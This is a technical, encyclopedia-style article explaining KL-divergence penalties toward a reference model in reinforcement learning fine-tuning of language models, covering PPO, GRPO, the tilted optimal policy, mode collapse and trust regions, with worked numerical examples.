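# KL regularization toward a reference model in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

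## Background: fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning

KL regularization toward a reference model is a technique for training large language models. Developers take a model that already writes competent text and train it further by reinforcement learning, so that its responses earn a higher reward. From that reward they subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The technique is older than large language models. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still use it as of 2026. Many recipes for training on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers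 now omit the penalty.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Generating a response means drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the draw produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

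log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y_t is the response's token at position t, s_t is the prompt followed by the response tokens before position t, and θ denotes the model's weights.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions can be defined as either single tokens or whole responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole response as one action, as do many implementations. This suits the usual case, in which the reward comes only once, after the last token.

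Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy has normally gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each next token across a very large body of text. SFT applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, after which the model answers questions and follows instructions. Both stages train the model to imitate text supplied by developers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own responses. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the policy generates responses, an assessment stage scores them, a training stage updates the weights, and the new policy generates again.

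### The policy gradient

The update has to raise the expected reward, J. Nobody can differentiate the reward with respect to the weights directly, because the reward depends on sampled text. The way around this is an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to the expected reward, it gives the policy gradient:

∇_θ J = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) ]

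The average is over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The factor ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely. The factor in front of it sets the sign and size of the step. There, r is the reward and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. Their difference, the advantage, measures how much better this response did than usual. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

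Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. It also reduces noise in the gradient estimate. If every response to a prompt earns a reward between 9 and 10, an update without a baseline strongly increases the probability of every sampled response, and sampling error obscures the useful differences between them.

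*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm behind most early RLHF. PPO samples a batch of responses, scores them and then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy no longer matches the version that generated the responses, so PPO weights each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that improves the objective, the gradient for that token drops to zero. This clipping acts as a kind of trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. For the baseline, PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, which predicts the reward still to come from each partial response. In language model training the critic is often about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to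 memory use.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that drops the critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to one question receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If all four succeed or all four fail, the reward supplies no gradient for that question. The original DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling.

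### Where the reward comes from

The number r has three common origins, and the case for a penalty differs between them.

A learned reward model is a network trained on human comparisons. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training fits a score r so that the modeled probability of preferring response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. The responses usually come from the model before reinforcement learning, so the reward model's training data contain few responses unlike that model's. This is one reason to keep the fine-tuned model close to its starting point.

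A program computes a verifiable reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or by running tests on its code. The program has to find the answer first, so developers ask the model to use a fixed format. Ackermann and colleagues describe a typical verifiable reward as one that adds a term for the right format to the term for correctness.

The third option is to use a language model as a judge. The developers prompt it with the question, the scoring criteria and, where one exists, the correct answer, then convert its verdict into a number. This method can score tasks such as written proofs, where many different texts are acceptable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) outlines the rubric version, in which the judge assesses explicit criteria one by one and the score depends strongly on the judge's quality.

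Some recipes combine a judge's grades with programmatic checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an agent's environment will return. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the mean is multiplied by five. Some of the data also comes with code that checks the prediction, giving 25 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The recipe mixes the judge and program signals at a ratio of nine to one. The small programmatic share is meant to discourage the policy from learning merely to please the judge.

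Researchers use the word "verifiable" loosely. Ackermann and colleagues include some judge-scored tasks under verifiable rewards, whereas Besta and colleagues reserve the term for automatic correctness checks and count a judge's verdict as AI feedback. The narrower usage is more helpful here because formatting or confident phrasing can persuade a judge to give a high score but cannot make a wrong answer pass an exact-match check. All of these rewards are still proxy rewards. Comparing an output with an answer key measures whether the answer is correct, but not whether the reasoning was readable or whether the model can still do other tasks, such as writing a polite letter.

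### KL divergence

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is the average, under p, of how much more probability p gives an outcome than q does, on a logarithmic scale:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the policy gives the two tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The first token contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.529 to the KL divergence, and the second contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.1 × (−1.609) = −0.161. The KL divergence is the sum, about 0.368 nats. This sum is never negative, even though individual terms can be.

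Swapping the two distributions changes the answer. Averaged over the reference model's probabilities, the same pair gives 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), about 0.511 nats. This asymmetry is why KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though practitioners often call it one. The two directions have names:

- Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own responses. It is large when the policy puts real probability on text that the reference model considers very unlikely.
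- Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference model's responses. It is large when the policy has nearly stopped producing text that the reference model produces often.

If the policy always picks the first token and the reference gives two tokens equal probability, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. A penalty on the reverse KL therefore stays modest and finite even when the policy abandons half of what the reference model would do. Lambert shows that minimizing the supervised fine-tuning loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL, from the distribution of the training data to the model. The penalty in reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL, which is also convenient to estimate because it is an average over responses the policy has just generated.

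For whole responses, the sum in the definition runs over every possible string. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this set is infinite, so that for neural language models nobody should expect to compute the exact value. The structure of the model helps, though. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is the log-ratio of two models:

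KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ_t ( log π_θ(y_t | s_t) − log π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) ], with y sampled from π_θ

Training code runs both the model being trained and the reference model over the sampled text, then computes the difference between the log-probabilities they assign to each token. These differences add up over a response, so an average gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A published KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

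### The penalized objective

With these pieces the objective fits on a line:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first average is over prompts and the policy's responses, and the KL is also averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL. If the first token in the two-token example earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the reference model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected reward of 0.9. At β = 0.1, its penalty is 0.037, which leaves 0.863, more than the reference model's 0.5. At β = 2, its penalty is 0.736, which leaves only 0.164, so the reference model scores higher. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty. The DeepSeekMath run used β = 0.04.

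### Policy, sampling policy and reference model

At the first training step, a single set of weights can fill every role in this setup. After that, different weights fill different roles, and much confusion about "the KL" in a training run comes from losing track of which two distributions it compares.

| Distribution | Its weights | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π_θ | Change with every update | Receives the gradient |
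| Sampling policy | Those of some recent version of the policy | Generates the responses in the batch |
| Reference model, π_ref | Usually fixed, often the model after SFT | Sets the point from which the KL penalty counts |

The sampling policy causes the most trouble. PPO's ratio compares the current policy with it, whereas the KL penalty depends on it only through the responses it generates. Large systems generate text with an inference engine and compute gradients with separate software, the trainer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) splits the resulting gap on each sampled token exactly into policy lag, which arises because the engine still holds older weights, and numerical discrepancy, which remains even when the weights agree. In the paper's runs, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant while the lag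 grew as the trainer's updates accumulated.

Small numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer can make training collapse, even when both use the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the engine's most likely next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by a blank line. The average gap was small in the experiments, but on some tokens the two log-probabilities differed by about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In one run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With an engine that matched the trainer bit for bit, the same recipe kept improving and reached 0.753. The collapse came from a mismatch between the policy and its sampler, so a plot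 of the KL to the reference model would not reveal its cause.

The term "reference policy" also causes confusion, because Li and colleagues use it for the version of the policy against which PPO clips its ratio, not for π_ref. Their experiment with a stale sampler also shows that two roles can share one set of weights for a long time. The sampling engine kept the initial weights for all 40 steps, and a frozen reference model would have had those same weights.

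### Why the starting point is worth something

Classical reinforcement learning often starts from a policy that acts randomly. Schulman and colleagues, for example, tested PPO on simulated robots controlled by small networks that began with random behavior. Some of their variants included a KL penalty, but it measured the distance from the latest version of the policy and served to limit the size of each update. A penalty on distance from the initial policy would have pulled the robots back toward random behavior.

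A language model could not start reinforcement learning from a random policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, such a policy would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 tries, so practically every reward would be zero, and so would the gradient. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning produce a policy that already succeeds often enough to learn from. *DeepSeekMath* reports that its model solved 82.9% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 46.8% of the harder MATH benchmark before reinforcement learning, and 88.2% and 51.7% after it. Most of the ability was there at the start, along with grammar, general knowledge and skills in other subjects that the mathematics reward did not measure. An update that damaged those would lose more than the five points it was meant to gain, and the loss might not show up in the reward.

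The value of staying close to the starting model depends on the task. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 8.2% of its test problems in Countdown, a number puzzle, before training and 46.5% after 40 steps. The model had little initial skill at the puzzle to protect, so a KL penalty would be worth using there only if it preserved the model's other abilities.

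## What the penalized objective asks for

For any β above zero, the penalized objective has exactly one optimum, and a short formula gives it. For a prompt x, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula for the tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the results add up to one. Much of the disagreement about what the penalty does is about how to interpret this formula and how closely real training follows it.

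### Deriving the tilted distribution

Fix one prompt and write the KL as an average over the policy's own responses. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · ( log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Pulling −β out of the average gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β ]

By the definition of the tilted distribution, log π_ref + r/β equals log π* + log Z(x). Substituting that leaves

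J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to π*. That KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the only optimum, and the objective's value there is β · log Z(x). The KL to π* that training reduces is different from the KL in the penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref.

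Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the equivalence still holds when the search is limited to certain distributions, such as those a particular network can represent. The best network is then the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*, though it may still be far from π*. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the same derivation and warns that it holds only when the penalty is nonzero, because the exponent r/β is undefined at β = 0.

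### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model usually gives A.

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL to reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.5 |

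At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which sum to Z = 1.749, and dividing by that sum gives the third row. The optimum scores log 1.749 = 0.559. The reference model has no KL penalty and scores 0.35, which is 0.209 lower. This difference equals its KL to the optimum, in agreement with the last equation of the derivation.

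A policy that always gives C earns the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. At β = 1 it scores −1.0, which is worse than no training. At β = 0.25 it scores 1.251, just below the optimum's 1.274.

### What β trades against what

Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

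β sets how much extra reward offsets a lower probability under the reference model. A response that is one nat less likely than another under the reference model needs β more reward to be equally likely under the optimal policy. The reference model makes B five times as likely as C, a gap of 1.61 nats, and C earns one more unit of reward. The optimal policy therefore makes them equally likely at β = 1/1.61, about 0.62. It favors B above that value and C below it. At β = 0.04, the DeepSeekMath setting, one unit of reward offsets 25 nats, a factor of 7 × 10^10 in probability.

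Only the ratio r/β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. This makes published values of β hard to compare. GRPO makes the comparison harder because it rescales rewards, which in effect changes β from question to question.

If two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, at every β. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because the optimal policy only multiplies reference probabilities by a factor that depends on reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, because the softmax keeps every token probability positive, but they do assign some responses probabilities so small that no training run would ever sample them.

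### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalizes. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) stands in for the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. In the example, C's reward advantage over A multiplies its probability relative to A's by 7.4 at β = 1 and by 2,981 at β = 0.25. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that the update is modest when the penalty is strong.

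On this view, reinforcement learning with the penalty is a case of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to minimize its reverse KL to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory rather than a single response.

Korbak and colleagues saw the main benefit in separating two decisions that reinforcement learning combines: which distribution the developers want, and how to sample from it. Developers can get samples through gradient training or through rejection sampling, which changes no weights. In the example, rejection sampling from the β = 1 optimum means drawing from the reference model, always keeping C, keeping B with probability 0.37 and A with probability 0.14, and drawing again after each rejection. That takes about four draws per accepted response, and about 18 at β = 0.25. Separating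 the decisions also distinguishes bad results caused by a badly chosen target from those caused by a poor approximation to a good one.

The same paper explains that without the penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward always gives C, the best response. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would change this, because putting any probability on another response lowers the average reward. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the single best output, but reply that a full distribution still carries the model's uncertainty, which good decoding methods use.

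From this they concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models, because it produces degenerate text without the divergence term, while other methods can minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning. Later results have weakened the first half of that argument. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) cite several efforts that improved performance at β = 0. In their own tests on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, lower β gave higher and steadier accuracy. However, those tests used a sharpened copy of the base model as the reference, and training toward that copy alone was unstable, so they are weaker evidence about the ordinary penalty. Even if the optimum without a penalty is degenerate, a run can avoid degenerate text by stopping well short of it.

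### Right-or-wrong rewards

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that the Bayesian reading is of little help in setting β. The formula is more helpful for this when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Without a penalty, a reward that depends only on correctness does not determine a unique optimal policy. Every policy that is always correct has an expected reward of 1, whether it repeats one answer or spreads its probability over a thousand. The training dynamics determine which of these policies a run approaches. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes an idealized model with no KL term, in which the correct answer that is most likely at the start ends up with all the probability, even though every correct answer receives the same reward.

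Any positive β breaks the tie. If C's reward in the example is changed to 1, B and C are both correct, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.46, 0.45 and 0.09 at β = 1, and 0.04, 0.80 and 0.16 at β = 0.25. As β falls toward zero, they approach 0, 0.83 and 0.17, which is the reference model restricted to its correct answers. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that it has the smallest reverse KL to the reference of any policy that is always correct. That KL equals log(1/A), where A is the share of the reference model's responses that are correct. Here A is 0.30, so the KL is 1.2 nats. A model that starts with 10% of its responses correct could in principle become always correct with a KL of 2.3 nats per response.

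The optimum converges to the filtered model in only one direction of the KL. The KL from the filtered model to the optimum, averaged over the filtered model's responses, falls from 0.62 nats at β = 1 to 0.04 at β = 0.25, and approaches zero as β shrinks further. The KL from the optimum to the filtered model is infinite at every β, because the optimum always gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. Developers therefore cannot drop β and train directly on the reverse KL to the filtered model. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so the KL would be infinite for every candidate policy and the objective could not rank them. The other direction is usable, but estimating it requires samples from the filtered model or a good substitute.

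Dymetman also derives the β that corresponds to a chosen share μ of correct responses at the optimum:

β = 1 / ( log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) )

To reach 90% correct, a reference model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23, one that starts at 50% needs about 0.455, and one that starts at 90% needs no tilt. A fixed β therefore sets a different target for each model and each question. Dymetman suggests choosing μ instead and estimating A from a batch of the reference model's responses.

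### Does the objective itself specify collapse?

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) argues that the objective itself causes this, because at common settings even a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would end up with few answers. The usual explanations are poor exploration and the choice of reverse KL, which is reputed to concentrate on a single mode, or cluster of likely outcomes.

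The paper's argument rests on the ratio formula. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as one with the same probability under the reference model. A learned reward model almost never gives two good responses identical scores, so at this setting the optimal policy in practice produces one response, or a few near-duplicates. If two correct solutions do receive equal rewards and the reference model makes one 15 times as likely as the other, the optimal policy does too, and lowering β does not change the ratio.

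GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute reverse KL's reputation for picking out one mode. It does so when the distribution being fitted is too simple to cover several, such as a single bell curve, but a flexible model can match a target with many modes using either direction of KL. Replacing the penalty with the forward KL changes the optimum to β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives 0.331, 0.225 and 0.444, with more weight on C than under reverse KL. Equally rewarded responses again keep their reference ratio. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the field's focus on reverse KL has led it to overlook other divergences as a remedy. The two positions are compatible if changing the divergence helps by altering how training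 proceeds rather than by specifying a more even optimum.

Whether the optimum counts as collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward response has high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that it cannot collapse, since every response the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. That is true, but a response with probability 10^-43 will almost never be sampled. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a more useful test: whether any correct answer becomes less likely than it was. With right-or-wrong rewards, none does at the optimum. In the version of the example where B and C are both correct, C rises from 0.05 to as much as 0.17. The criticism of the objective is therefore well supported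 for graded rewards with a small β. For right-or-wrong rewards, it shows only that the optimum inherits the reference model's imbalance, not that it adds to it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that rare successes count for more.

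### A remedy and its tests

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum spreads evenly over good answers. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), works within each batch:

1. Choose a threshold that separates good responses from the rest.
2. Among the good responses, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards alone.

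The added term cancels the reference probability of y in the tilted formula, so every good response gets the same weight as the anchor. If B and C are both correct and β = 0.25, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.40. The optimal probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.04, 0.80 and 0.16 to about 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. When rewards are graded, the drawback is that MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold. For example, if C's original reward were 2, a threshold of 1 would reduce it to the same 1.40.

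In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any valid answer equally. With the ordinary penalty, at several values of β, all but one run ended up producing a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model produces more often, but some settled on 2. The exact optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that settled on 2 had not reached it, and something other than the objective's target must have caused that result.

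On open-ended chat prompts the gains were smaller. MARA's responses averaged 1.45 on a separate reward model, against 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA. The average number of distinct answers in ten samples rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the error bars, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly. The forward-KL version did better, with an average reward of 1.60 and 4.62 distinct answers. In a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, and their structural diversity changed little.

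### Where training and the optimum part ways

At β = 0.04, the formula implies that a model that initially answers a question correctly once in a million tries should end up answering it correctly more than 99.99% of the time. The DeepSeekMath run used that value and reached 51.7% on MATH. Neither the use of held-out problems nor GRPO's rescaling of rewards explains a gap that large. At such settings, the penalty does not limit accuracy, and a run ends far from the tilted distribution.

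Part of the reason is that the formula averages over all possible responses, while a real update uses only a handful. Fan and colleagues work out the optimum for one sampled group. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.2, a common correct answer with 0.7 and a rare correct answer with 0.1, and a group of four contains the common answer three times and the wrong one once. With GRPO's advantages and β = 1, the common answer's weight is multiplied by 1.54 and the wrong answer's by 0.65. The rare answer did not appear, so its weight stays at 0.1. The weights now sum to 1.31, so renormalizing lowers the rare answer's probability to 0.076, even though it is correct.

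Fan and colleagues prove that unsampled answers lose probability in this way whenever each correct answer in the group is more likely than each wrong one. This condition typically holds for questions the model already handles well. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, this loss of probability can also spread to related questions. A single step moves only part of the way toward the group's optimum, but the losses can add up over many steps.

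Dymetman's explanation is that a network can easily repeat one correct answer, but generating only correct answers in the reference model's proportions requires coordinated choices at every token. As β shrinks, any gain in accuracy outweighs closeness to the reference, so the objective favors whichever accurate policy the network can represent. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them, although nine sequences are correct. A policy with the same restriction could have come almost twice as close to the filtered model.

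A transformer conditions on the whole preceding text, and nobody has measured how much this limitation matters at full scale. But Dymetman found that a policy able to represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed at small β when gradient ascent started from the reference model.

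## The penalty compared with trust regions

Reinforcement learning on a language model often limits the policy's movement with both a KL penalty and a trust region. The penalty grows with distance from the reference model, while a trust region limits how far one round of updates can move the policy from its latest version. Researchers describe both as keeping the policy close, and both can use the same KL formula, but only the penalty changes which policy is optimal. A trust region doesn't, because each round starts where the last one ended, so the policy can still move any distance over enough rounds.

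### The bound behind trust regions

A policy gradient estimate comes from data that an earlier version of the policy generated. Once the policy changes, it reaches different situations, or states, about which the old data contain little. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a lower bound on the new policy's performance that accounts for this:

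η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max_s KL( π_old(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | s) ), with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t. L estimates η using the new policy's action probabilities in the states that the old policy visited. A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and the maximum runs over all states. If the new policy equals the old one, the KL is zero and the right-hand side equals the current performance. Any policy that raises the right-hand side therefore raises true performance by at least as much, so repeating this update never makes the policy worse.

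This guarantee covers whatever reward the training uses. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the bound guarantees steady improvement on the flawed proxy.

The constant C makes the bound impractical as a training objective. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL of 0.001 nats would lower the bound by about 40 units of reward. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) instead maximizes L subject to a limit δ on the KL averaged over states. It computes a step, measures the resulting KL and shortens the step until the KL is below δ.

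*Trust Region Policy Optimization* puts the old policy first in the KL, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for either direction. The KL in either direction bounds the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and is the same if the two policies are swapped. The direction does matter for the penalty to a fixed reference model, because forward and reverse KL have different optima.

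### PPO's two forms

TRPO needs second-order information about the policy, which is expensive for large networks. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues tried two cheaper ways to limit the step. The first is clipping. With ρ for a sampled action's probability ratio and A for its advantage, each action contributes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, an action whose probability ratio is outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε keeps its gradient if the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the update can move it back.

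The second form subtracts β · KL(π_old ‖ π_new) and adjusts β after every round. β doubles if the measured KL is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves if the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. This β multiplies the distance from the previous policy, so it is a different quantity from the β of the penalized objective.

Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, and the best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Updates with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. Fixed penalty coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69, so results changed little over a thirtyfold range. A coefficient can vary this much without great harm when it only sets the length of each step, but with a fixed reference, β also determines which policy training should end at.

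*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly if each sample has its own coefficient and that coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping range. The two losses gave indistinguishable training curves on five robot benchmarks.

Clipping does not guarantee that an action's probability ratio stays within the clipping band. It zeroes the action's gradient once the ratio leaves the band, but all actions share the policy's weights, so the gradients of other actions can push the ratio further out. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* that clipping makes large ratios less likely but does not prevent them.

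### Mirror descent

Tomar and colleagues start from mirror descent, an optimization method that repeatedly maximizes a local estimate of the objective minus a distance from the current point. Applied to a policy with KL as the distance, each round solves

π_{k+1} = argmax over π of E[ A_k ] − (1/t_k) · KL(π ‖ π_k)

where A_k is the advantage under the current policy π_k and t_k is the step size. If the policy can represent any distribution, the solution is

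π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp( t_k · Q_k(s, a) )

Q_k(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following π_k. The next policy is the tilted distribution with the latest policy, π_k, in place of the reference model and 1/t_k in place of β.

A neural network cannot reach this solution directly, so their algorithm, MDPO, takes several gradient steps toward it on the same data. One step would not be enough, because the policy equals π_k at the start of a round, where the KL is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The KL term therefore has no effect on the first step, which is an ordinary policy gradient step. In the experiments, ten steps per round worked best.

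The DeepSeekMath run made one update per round of sampling, so the probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy was always 1, apart from numerical error, and clipping had no effect. The penalty toward the reference model was the only term in the loss that limited how far the policy moved over the run.

Tomar and colleagues compared the algorithms on six simulated robot tasks with five runs each. MDPO averaged 4,834 on a walking task, against 4,473 for TRPO and 1,490 for PPO. TRPO averaged 4,414 on a humanoid task, against 3,234 for MDPO and 529 for PPO. A strict constraint on each step is therefore not always necessary for good results. PPO may not rank last with language models, where the policies and the data are very different.

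Classical reinforcement learning also uses fixed references. Tomar and colleagues show that replacing π_k in the KL with the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, produces soft actor-critic, a popular robot-control algorithm. The KL to the uniform policy equals a constant minus the entropy, so the algorithm's entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. The bonus keeps the robot exploring and, like any such penalty, changes the optimum.

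### Many short rounds equal one weak penalty

When a whole response counts as one action, Q is just the reward r(x, y) and does not depend on the policy. The effect of repeated rounds then follows in a few lines. Regularize each round to the latest policy at strength β and solve it exactly:

π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 · exp(2r/β)

π_i ∝ π_0 · exp(i · r/β) = π_0 · exp( r / (β/i) )

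So i rounds at strength β give the same policy as one round against the first policy at strength β/i. In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from first policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
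| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
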